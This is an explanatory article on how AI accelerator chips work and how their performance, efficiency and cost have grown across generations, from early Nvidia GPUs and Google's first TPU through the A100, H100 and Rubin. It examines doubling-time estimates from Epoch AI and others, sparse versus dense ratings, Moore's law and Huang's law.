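# How AI accelerator performance, production and spending have grown over successive chip generations

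## What an AI accelerator is and how its progress is measured

An AI accelerator is a computer chip specialised for the arithmetic used in AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. AI companies use thousands of these chips, first to train a model and then to run it for users. The chips have become faster with every generation since the graphics chips of the 2000s, and factory output and spending have risen too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published estimates of the growth in a single chip's speed that range from about 20% to 60% a year, partly because the estimates cover different things.

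### Matrix multiplication and parallel hardware

An AI model consists mostly of stored numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products. Doing this for many lists at once is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers. Each entry in the result comes from multiplying a row of the first table by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the products. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that operations of this type made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in training BERT, an early language model.

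Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at the same time.

A general processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work. Its designers assume a program full of branches, where each step may depend on the last, so they use much of the silicon for caches that keep data close and for logic that determines the next step. GPU designers use more of their transistors for arithmetic, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to its programming guide explains, and accept that any single sequence of steps will run more slowly. This trade-off works because a GPU runs the same program on many pieces of data. NYU CDS's *Introduction to GPUs* adds that a GPU can also use less cache because it calculates with some pieces while others wait for memory.

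Google's first TPU went further, with about 30% of the chip used for arithmetic units and very little for control logic, according to lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing. Its core was a grid of multipliers, called a systolic array, in which numbers pass from one multiplier to its neighbour. The chip therefore does not have to fetch a number from memory again for each use. This is especially useful in the 4,096-wide example, where every input number takes part in 4,096 multiplications. Nvidia's GPUs now also contain matrix units, called Tensor Cores.

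### From the transistor to the rack

The smallest part of an accelerator is the transistor, a microscopic switch. Factories print billions of them on a silicon wafer and cut the wafer into dies. Die size is limited because the lithography machine that prints the pattern can cover at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure (the reticle limit), and because larger dies are more likely to have defects, as Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) notes. The largest dies have reached the reticle limit, so designers join several dies to make larger chips. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has two compute dies of the maximum size connected by a fast link. According to Nvidia, the pair has 336 billion transistors and 896 Tensor Cores.

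High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits next to the dies and holds the model's weights while the chip works. It consists of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the logic. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, in stacks twelve chips high. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Logic and memory sit side by side on a thin wiring layer, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes using a method it calls CoWoS. The whole assembly is called the package, and this is nearly always what people in the field mean by "a chip" or "a GPU".

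Large models do not fit on one package, so the next unit up is the server or rack. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs through links fast enough for the GPUs to work on one model together. Running the racks also requires network switches, storage, cooling and power supply. Epoch AI leaves all of these out when it adds up what an accelerator costs to make, so its cost per chip is well below the cost of deploying that chip.

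### What each yardstick counts

**Transistor count** is the oldest measure, and it depends on which parts are included. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors in its logic and another 2.5 trillion in its memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Nvidia's figure for the full rack is 220 trillion, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported. The memory of the rack's 72 GPUs accounts for about 180 trillion of these, or roughly four fifths. Transistor count also doesn't measure how much computing the transistors do. In Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2023, the count doubled every 2.9 years and the speed of the chips doubled every 2.3, so designers were also getting more out of each transistor.

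**Peak performance** is the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a chip would perform if all its arithmetic units were always busy. A floating-point number is one written in a binary version of scientific notation. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion of these operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion. Real programs run slower, at 20% to 70% of peak when training AI models and 5% to 20% in ordinary supercomputing work, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI still compares chips by peak performance because manufacturers publish it for every chip, but treats it as an upper bound.

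A peak figure means little without its **number format**, the number of bits that represent each value. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 or 32 bits. AI models tolerate much coarser numbers, and a multiplier for short numbers takes less silicon, so more of them fit on a die. Epoch AI gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed. Individual chips stray far from it, because designers decide which formats get the most silicon. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and Rubin compare like this:

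| Format | H100, teraFLOP/s | Rubin, teraFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | 130 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, matrix units | no rating | 35,000 | – |

Rubin is thus about twice, four times or nine times as fast as the H100, depending on the measure. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed gives a figure of 35 times. That comparison makes some sense if developers have moved from 16 bits to 4, and many have moved at least part of the way for running finished models. For training, they often keep more bits to protect the model's accuracy.

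**Dense and sparse ratings** on datasheets often cause confusion. A dense rating counts every multiplication, while a sparse rating assumes that at least two weights in every block of four are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a paper on shrinking language models, explains that the chip stores only the non-zero weights, along with small indices that record their positions. It uses the indices to pick out the matching entries in the table the weights are multiplied by, and skips the multiplications by zero. This halves the work. The multipliers run no faster, but the rated speed doubles because the rating includes the skipped operations.

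Nvidia introduced the scheme with its Ampere chips. In the company's own tests, described in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), only large matrix multiplications came close to the promised twofold speedup. Ordinary weights do not fit the required pattern, so a developer has to set some of them to zero and then recover the lost accuracy. Training is harder still, because the zeros have to lie along the direction in which the chip sums its products. They do when the model computes an answer, but the step that corrects the weights uses the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros may not line up.

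Many headline figures have nonetheless been sparse ratings. Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The computing service Tübingen ML Cloud explains to its users that this figure is "with sparsity" and that the speed without it is half. Halving a sparse figure no longer always gives the dense one. For a rack of the first Blackwell chips, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, Nvidia lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 720 dense at 4 bits, still a factor of 2. For the later Blackwell Ultra rack it lists 1,440 and 1,080, a factor of 1.33, and for a single Rubin GPU it lists 50 and 35, a factor of 1.43.

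The distinction between sparse and dense ratings can change how large a generation's gain appears. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that it had five times Blackwell's performance at inference (running a finished model), with 50 petaFLOP/s against 10. But the 50 is a sparse rating, while the 10 matches the Blackwell rack's dense rating of 720 petaFLOP/s divided among its 72 GPUs. The gain is 3.5 times if both ratings are dense and 2.5 times if both are sparse.

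**Memory bandwidth**, the rate at which data moves between the HBM and the logic, also limits speed. A computation takes at least as long as the chip needs to do the arithmetic at peak speed, and at least as long as it needs to move the data. A model of 70 billion weights at 8 bits each just fits into the 80 gigabytes of an H100. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all the weights once, which takes 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, would take 0.07 milliseconds. The matrix units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same memory bandwidth would be no faster. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight for many multiplications every time it reads it.

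The same limit affects training, but less severely. In the BERT measurements, matrix operations made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but took only 61% of the running time. The remaining 0.2% took the other 39%, mostly because those steps move a lot of data and do little calculation. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, concludes that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limiting factor by itself. Engineers call the limit set by memory the "memory wall". According to Epoch AI, both the capacity and the bandwidth of accelerator memory doubled only about every four years up to 2023. Rubin greatly increases memory bandwidth, though the exact figure is uncertain. Nvidia gave it as up to 22 terabytes per second in July 2026, but its product page now lists 19.2.

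**FLOP/s per dollar** comes closer to what a buyer cares about. Between 2016 and 2022, the release price of Nvidia's flagship rose from $5,700 for the P100 to $34,000 for the H100, but Epoch AI reports that the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That figure seems to compare the H100 at 8 bits with the P100 at 16 bits. With both at 16 bits, the H100 is about 52 times as fast at six times the price, which gives roughly nine times as much computation per dollar. Prices are also an imperfect measure because large customers negotiate in private. The choice of format can change which chip ranks higher. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that an AMD graphics card gave the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but at 4 bits an Nvidia card gave about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card.

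**FLOP/s per watt** usually means peak speed divided by rated power, which is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. For the H100, that is 989 teraFLOP/s divided by 700 watts, or 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt. Actual power use varies with the workload, and moving data can use more energy than computing on it. Xu and colleagues therefore want any such figure to be reported with the exact workload and the power draw of the whole machine, including memory and network.

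Some recent measures use performance on real workloads instead of peak figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and reports how many agents a system can serve at acceptable speed per megawatt of measured power. The two approaches can give very different results. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

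### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on this subject switch between yearly growth and doubling times, and it helps to be able to convert one into the other. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by g^T after T years. Setting g^T equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln g

The 16-bit speed of AI chips, excluding matrix units, has grown by a factor of 1.36 a year, according to Epoch AI. The doubling time T is therefore ln 2 / ln 1.36 = 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.3 years. The world's total AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents (multiples of one H100's speed), has grown much faster. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that it has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which gives a T of 0.693 / 1.194 = 0.58 years, or 7 months. Better chips can explain only a small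 part of this growth, so most of it must come from making more chips. The pace has also slowed. Since 2024 the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, Epoch AI finds, which gives a doubling time of 9 months.

Small differences in the annual growth factor g compound over time. The factor of 1.36 gives a 22-fold gain over ten years. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 reports that machine learning performance per chip has grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015, which gives a 110-fold gain over ten years. The faster rate probably includes the matrix units and shorter formats that the slower one excludes. Epoch AI gave a rate of 20% a year when it announced its chip database, and that rate also excludes them. It is unclear why it is so far below 36%, but it may be based on a different selection of chips.

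The formula can also catch errors. The same overview reports that leading chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since 40% annual growth means doubling in 2.06 years, while doubling every 2.7 years means 29% annual growth. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives consistent figures of 40% annual growth and a doubling time of two years.

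### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

These rates are usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The law describes a trend in the industry and doesn't follow from physics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, proposed that the count would double every year for ten years. He later called this "a wild extrapolation", according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years.

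Each new process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, used to shrink a transistor's length and width by 30%. This roughly halved its area, so twice as many fitted in the same space, and the cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Whether AI chips still keep to Moore's interval depends on what counts as a chip. Transistor counts rose from 80 billion in the H100 in 2022 to 336 billion in Rubin in 2026, a little over two doublings in four years, in line with that interval. But the H100 has one logic die and Rubin has two, so the count per die has doubled only once.

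Moore's law describes only the number of transistors on a chip. It was so valuable for decades because of a companion rule that Robert Dennard of IBM formulated in 1974: as transistors shrink, the power that a given area of chip consumes stays the same. The power of a switching transistor is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Shrinking the transistor's dimensions by 30% reduces C to 0.7 of its old value, and lowering the voltage in the same proportion reduces V² to about 0.5. If the frequency then rises by 40%, the transistor uses about half as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so total power stays the same while each transistor runs 40% faster.

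This stopped in the mid-2000s. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and below about 65 nanometres this leakage grew exponentially, according to an expert quoted by the chip company Rambus. Further cuts in voltage became impractical. If V stays at its old value in the sum above, doubling the transistors at an unchanged clock raises the power of the same area by 40%, and raising the clock as well doubles the original power. Manufacturers have kept shrinking transistors, but "you really can't get the reliable decreases in power anymore", as the Rambus engineer Steven Woo says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*.

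This removed the easiest way to make AI chips faster. In its 2023 study of accelerators, Epoch AI found no significant change in clock frequency since 2010. Designers instead added more units that work in parallel, used numbers with fewer bits, and built circuits specialized for matrix multiplication. They also let power consumption rise. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and a typical AI chip today draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven.

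## 2006 to 2019: from graphics chips to chips with matrix units

Graphics chips (GPUs) turned out to be useful for AI because they do many calculations at once. For each frame of a game, a GPU works out the colour of millions of pixels. The calculation is nearly the same for every pixel, so GPU makers filled their chips with small arithmetic units that work side by side. Until the mid-2000s, programmers could hardly use these units for anything but graphics. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for writing general programs that run on its GPUs.

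Manufacturers also began to publish FLOP/s ratings at about this time. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists fourteen graphics chips from before 2006, only one of which has a rating. The GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 and most later cards have one, which is partly why the study starts in that year.

The arithmetic of neural networks is just as repetitive. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, with eight layers and almost 60 million weights, won ImageNet, a competition in recognising what photographs show. Its creators had trained it on two gaming cards. The main data-centre chips of the next few years had these specifications:

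| Chip | Year | Transistors, billion | Die, mm² | Rated power, watts | 32-bit teraFLOP/s | Fastest rating, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia K40 | 2013 | 7.1 | 551 | 235 | 5.0 | 5.0 (32-bit) |
| Nvidia M40 | 2015 | 8.0 | 601 | 250 | 6.8 | 6.8 (32-bit) |
| Google TPU | 2015 | unpublished | at most 331 | 75 | – | 92 (8-bit integers) |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 300 | 10.6 | 21.2 (16-bit) |
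| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 815 | 300 | 15.7 | 125 (16-bit, matrix units) |

### Pascal and the first TPU

A GPU's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units times the clock frequency times two, because each unit can finish one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The M40 had 3,072 units for 32-bit numbers and ran at 1.114 gigahertz, which gives 6.8 teraFLOP/s. That was 36% more than the K40, though the M40 had only 13% more transistors. Nvidia had raised the clock frequency and cut the number of 64-bit units, which neural networks do not need, from 960 to 96, according to its white paper on the V100 (2017).

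The P100, part of Nvidia's Pascal generation, used a new 16-nanometre process that fitted 1.9 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as the M40 had. Nvidia used many of them to bring back the 64-bit units for scientific computing, so 32-bit speed rose by only 56%. The more important change for AI was that each 32-bit unit could now handle two 16-bit numbers at once, which gave a peak 16-bit speed of 21.2 teraFLOP/s. According to Nvidia's technical overview of the chip, most developers still trained models with 32-bit numbers, so they had to change their programs to benefit. The P100 was also the first GPU with the second version of high-bandwidth memory, HBM2, which supplied 732 gigabytes per second.

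Google had already built a more specialised chip. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech recognition networks would require twice as much data-centre capacity. In 15 months the company designed, built and installed the chip to run such networks, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. It did only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

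This first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers running at 700 megahertz. Each multiplier did two operations per cycle, which gives 65,536 × 2 × 0.7 billion, or about 92 trillion operations per second. These were 8-bit integer operations, so the figure is not in FLOP/s. The short format explains much of the speed. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplier can take a sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. On paper, the TPU's 8-bit rate was more than four times the P100's 16-bit rate, though the TPU had a quarter of the rated power and used an older, 28-nanometre process.

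Google compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 on six networks that represented 95% of its inference work. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast. The K80 was at a disadvantage because users were waiting for answers, so Google could not group many requests together to keep the GPU busy. Google had also switched off the mode that raises the K80's clock speed. The TPU also fell short of its peak speed, because its memory supplied just 34 gigabytes per second, which limited performance on four of the six networks. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have run three times as fast with the K80's memory.

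### What a tensor core does

Nvidia first put tensor cores, its matrix units, into a GPU in 2017. The V100, the first chip of its Volta generation, has 640 of them. Each one works on tables of four rows and four columns and computes

D = A × B + C

The entry in row i and column j of the result is

d_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + a_i3 b_3j + a_i4 b_4j + c_ij

There are 16 such entries with four products each, so the tensor core performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions in one clock cycle. The numbers in A and B have 16 bits. Nvidia's programming guide to tensor cores explains that the unit keeps each product at full precision and can add the products in 32 bits. The longer format matters for the sum because adding 1 to 2,048 in 16 bits gives 2,048 again, so a long sum of small products would stop growing.

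To multiply two larger tables, say 4,096 by 4,096, the chip divides each into tiles of four by four, 1,024 along each side. For each tile of the result, it multiplies a row of tiles from the first table by a column from the second, one pair per step. The D from each step becomes the C of the next, so the sum accumulates over 1,024 steps. The whole multiplication takes 1,024³ steps, or about 1.07 billion. With 640 tensor cores at 1.53 gigahertz, the V100 needs 1.1 milliseconds at peak speed, while the P100 would need 6.5 milliseconds at 16 bits. Programmers don't have to manage the individual steps, because a group of 32 threads requests a whole 16 by 16 multiplication, which contains 64 of them.

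The V100 thus has 5.9 times the 16-bit speed of the P100 with 38% more transistors. Both chips consist of repeated blocks, 56 in the P100 and 80 in the V100. A P100 block can do 128 multiply-and-add operations per cycle at 16 bits, and the eight tensor cores in a V100 block can do 512. The gain is therefore

4 (work per block) × 1.43 (blocks) × 1.03 (clock) = 5.9

The factor of 4 came from the tensor cores. The extra blocks took up most of the extra silicon. The new process raised transistor density by only 3%, so Nvidia made room for the blocks with a larger die, which was already close to the reticle limit.

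Matrix units use less energy per multiplication than ordinary arithmetic units, which spend most of their energy on things other than arithmetic. For each instruction, the chip has to fetch and decode it, read the inputs from a small local memory called a register file and write the result back. John Hennessy of Stanford lists 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication, 6 for one access to the register file and 20 to 40 for the control of one instruction. His control figure is for a general processor, and the overhead is smaller on a GPU, where 32 threads share each instruction, but the principle is the same. If the control of one instruction takes 30 picojoules and the instruction triggers 64 multiplications, the overhead is about half a picojoule for each. A tensor core also reads fewer inputs, since it needs only the 32 numbers in A and B, while 64 separate multiplications need 128. In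 slides for the ACM in 2022, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally summed this up as "Specialized Instructions Amortize Overhead".

Nvidia usually gave the gain as twelvefold for training and sixfold for inference, as in Larkin (2018), *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*. For the training figure, it compared the V100's tensor cores with the P100 at 32 bits, reasoning that people had previously trained in 32 bits. Developers saw smaller gains in practice. In Nvidia's own tests, the V100 multiplied matrices a little over nine times as fast as the P100 did at 32 bits, and an eight-GPU server trained models up to three times as fast as its predecessor. Memory bandwidth had risen by only 23%, and training steps other than matrix multiplication gained nothing from the tensor cores. Early software also had to request the tensor cores explicitly and use matrices whose dimensions were multiples of four or eight,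 or the work would run on the ordinary units.

### How fast were GPUs improving?

Several groups tried to measure the pace of GPU progress in these years, and their doubling times range from about one year to five. Epoch AI's study of price-performance is the largest of those that look at cost. It combined a list of 223 GPUs from the Median Group with 413 from Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*. After removing duplicates and everything from before 2006, Epoch AI had 470 GPUs released up to 2021. It fitted an exponential trend to their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, then repeated the analysis for smaller groups:

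| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar, years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 32 bits | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Those with a 16-bit rating, at 16 bits | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The estimated doubling time varies by almost a year depending on which chips are included. To build the machine learning group, Epoch AI recorded the GPUs used in 75 papers on milestone models. The older GPUs were average for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Part of the faster trend may therefore come from laboratories buying better cards rather than from the cards themselves improving faster. The group also has only 26 chips, so its uncertainty interval is wide enough to include the figure for all GPUs. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time of about 2.5 years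 best describes the period.

Studies of speed without price gave similar results. Su and colleagues (2017), whom Epoch AI cites, found that GPU FLOP/s doubled every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2017, and Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.31 years for its own set of 470 GPUs. Sun and colleagues collected data on 4,031 CPUs and GPUs released since 2000, 1,929 of them GPUs, and found that GPU FLOP/s per watt doubled every three to four years. Efficiency grew more slowly than speed because the power draw of flagship GPUs also rose, from 150 watts to about 300.

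GPU clocks tripled, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, with the biggest jump in the Pascal generation. Speed that doubles every 2.4 years grows 32-fold in twelve years, so the faster clock leaves more than a factor of ten to explain, and most of that has to come from additional arithmetic units. Sun and colleagues call rising clock frequency the most important reason for the gains in speed, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers.

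The slowest estimate comes from AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a study by Asya Bergal. She collected launch prices and also 38,138 prices at which online shops had offered 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. She then followed the cheapest computing available at each time, leaving out the lowest 5% of the shop prices as possible flukes. The yearly price falls she reports correspond to these doubling times for operations per dollar:

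| Number format | Launch prices, years | Street prices, years |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 16-bit | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 16-bit, with tensor cores | 1.1 | 1.4 |

In every format, performance per dollar improved more slowly when measured with street prices than with launch prices. One reason is that cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs in 2017, which raised street prices but not launch prices. The two sets of prices also cover different periods, but Bergal found that this explains only part of the gap at 32 bits. She preferred street prices because they are closer to what people paid, but they came from shops selling single cards, and a company buying thousands may have paid a different price.

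The number format made a much larger difference. Operations per dollar doubled more than three times as fast with 16-bit numbers and tensor cores as with 32-bit numbers. AI Impacts suggests that this may be a "catching up" effect, in which designers gave more of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic. Such a shift ends when there is no more chip area to reassign. The faster trend is also based on only nine data points, which Epoch AI considered too few.

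The launch-price column of Epoch AI's comparison table gives doubling times of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 years. These figures seem to come from treating yearly price falls of 17%, 26% and 46% as yearly growth in operations per dollar. But when a price falls by 46%, 54% of it remains, so a dollar buys 1.85 times as much and operations per dollar double in 1.1 years. That corrected figure matches the pace of "Huang's law", which Epoch AI considered strongly overstated.

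### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced "a new law" at the company's 2018 conference. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes him as saying that GPUs had accelerated molecular dynamics simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law. That is a doubling time of 1.08 years (5 × ln 2 / ln 25). Perry (2018) named it Huang's law in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, and reported that Huang wanted to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as in circuits.

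Huang was describing the speedup of one kind of program, including gains from better software, while Epoch AI was measuring 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, so they can both be right. In Nvidia's later, broader version of the law, GPUs double AI performance every year, according to Merritt in *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*. That version is easier to check because Nvidia has published the numbers behind it.

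A chart in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) shows the inference speed of a single chip rising a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, the P100 and V100 figures are for 16-bit numbers, and the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes sparsity. Dally attributed a factor of about 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, and 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. Sparsity accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

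With the format held fixed at 32 bits, however, the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s on its ordinary units, 17 times as much as the K20X. Over ten years, that is a doubling time of 2.4 years, almost the same as in the studies by Su and colleagues and by Epoch AI. The disagreement about Huang's law is therefore almost entirely about whether to count gains from shorter formats, matrix units and sparsity. These gains are real for a company that runs its models at 8 bits, but they are a poor basis for extrapolation because a developer can move from 32 bits to 8 only once.

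In a later version of the chart, included in slides on the National Academies' site, Nvidia adds the Blackwell-generation B200 and reports a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. The move to 4-bit numbers doubles the contribution of number formats to a factor of 32, and the chart includes a new factor of 2 for die size. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then to 1.

All these studies cover a market in which most GPUs went into gaming computers. Epoch AI's more recent *Chip performance per dollar* weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it. It also multiplies speed by the number of bits, so that a shorter number format does not by itself count as progress. It estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

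### The 2022 forecast of physical limits

In 2022 Epoch AI also tried to work out when the progress of GPUs would end. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two properties, the number of cores (ordinary arithmetic units) and the process size in nanometres, account for 95% of the variation in their 32-bit speed on a logarithmic scale. The fitted formula is

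log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The formula gives about 11 teraFLOP/s for the V100, which has 5,120 cores and is made on a 12-nanometre process. The actual figure is 15.7, so the formula is a rough guide to any single chip.

Epoch AI then extended both trends until they met a limit. It assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at a size most likely below 3 nanometres and no smaller than about 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum that Epoch AI based on past chips, among which the lowest number was 600,000. It ran the projection 1,000 times with different values for the limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and all progress stops around 2033. The range for the end of progress was 2027 to 2035, at a final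 speed of 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s.

The chips of 2026 have reached the bottom of that range. Rubin's ordinary units are rated at 130 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits. An earlier Nvidia chip, the L40, had come close with about 90 teraFLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study. But Rubin has two compute dies, and the forecast assumed that future GPUs would stay about the same size. Each die contributes 65 teraFLOP/s, slightly less than the single die of the H100 four years earlier.

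This apparent early plateau is weak evidence that transistors have hit a physical limit. Rubin has about twice as many transistors per die as the H100, but Nvidia used the extra ones for other things. At 16 bits, its matrix units reach 4,000 teraFLOP/s, four times the upper end of the forecast, which explicitly excluded tensor cores. Epoch AI also excluded chips with stacked layers of logic, and it used process size to approximate real transistor dimensions, though it noted that the term seems to be "made-up". The dates it gave for the end of progress are still in the future, but by 2026, 32-bit speed on ordinary units had become a poor measure of what an AI chip can do.

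## 2020 to 2023: the Ampere and Hopper generations

Nvidia followed the V100 with the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, the first chips of its Ampere and Hopper generations. By then a single training run could occupy thousands of GPUs. The language model Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, took eight weeks to train on 2,048 A100s, according to NVIDIA (2022). In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory.

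| | A100 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm (N7) | 4N | 4N |
| Transistors, billion | 54.2 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, mm² | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| 16-bit speed, teraFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 624 (integers only) | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 40 or 80 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.6 or 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
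| Rated power, watts | 400 | 700 | 700 |

The speeds are dense ratings for the matrix units. Other tables often give slightly different numbers for the H100 because Nvidia's launch documents contained only estimates of 1,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 3 terabytes per second. Nvidia's product page has the final figures. The A100 has two bandwidths because Nvidia first sold it with 40 gigabytes of memory and later with 80. The online summary *H100 white paper* gives 2 terabytes per second for the 80-gigabyte version.

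### Shorter numbers for training

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent determines how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa determines its precision. With Ampere and Hopper, Nvidia added number formats that let developers use the matrix units for more of their work.

When the A100 came out, developers still trained models in 32 bits by default and did not use the tensor cores, according to NVIDIA (2020). The A100 added a format called TF32, which has the 8-bit exponent of an ordinary 32-bit number but only 10 bits of mantissa, as many as a 16-bit number. The tensor cores read 32-bit numbers, multiply them at the lower precision and return 32-bit results, so existing programs could use the tensor cores without changes. TF32 has a peak speed of 156 teraFLOP/s, eight times that of the A100's ordinary 32-bit units.

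The H100 added support for two 8-bit floating-point formats. One has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to 2, compared with 1,024 for the standard 16-bit format. The other moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, which makes its range wider and its steps coarser.

Using 8-bit numbers can easily ruin a model's accuracy, so Nvidia combined them with software and circuits that it calls the transformer engine. The engine collects statistics on the results of each layer and chooses between 8 and 16 bits for the next layer. It also scales the numbers to fit the range of the chosen format.

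### Where the H100's speed came from

The blocks that make up an Nvidia GPU, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors, each contain four tensor cores in the A100 and H100. A block in the A100 can do 1,024 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle at 16 bits, and a block in the H100 can do 2,048. Each of these counts as two operations, so the peak speeds are

A100: 108 blocks × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion cycles per second = 312 trillion

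H100: 132 blocks × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989 trillion

The table below divides the gain into its factors and compares it with the previous step, from the V100 to the A100.

| | V100 to A100 | A100 to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Work per block per cycle | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Number of blocks | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Clock frequency | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| **16-bit speed** | **2.5** | **3.2** |
| Transistors | 2.6 | 1.5 |
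| Rated power | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Speed per watt | 1.9 | 1.8 |

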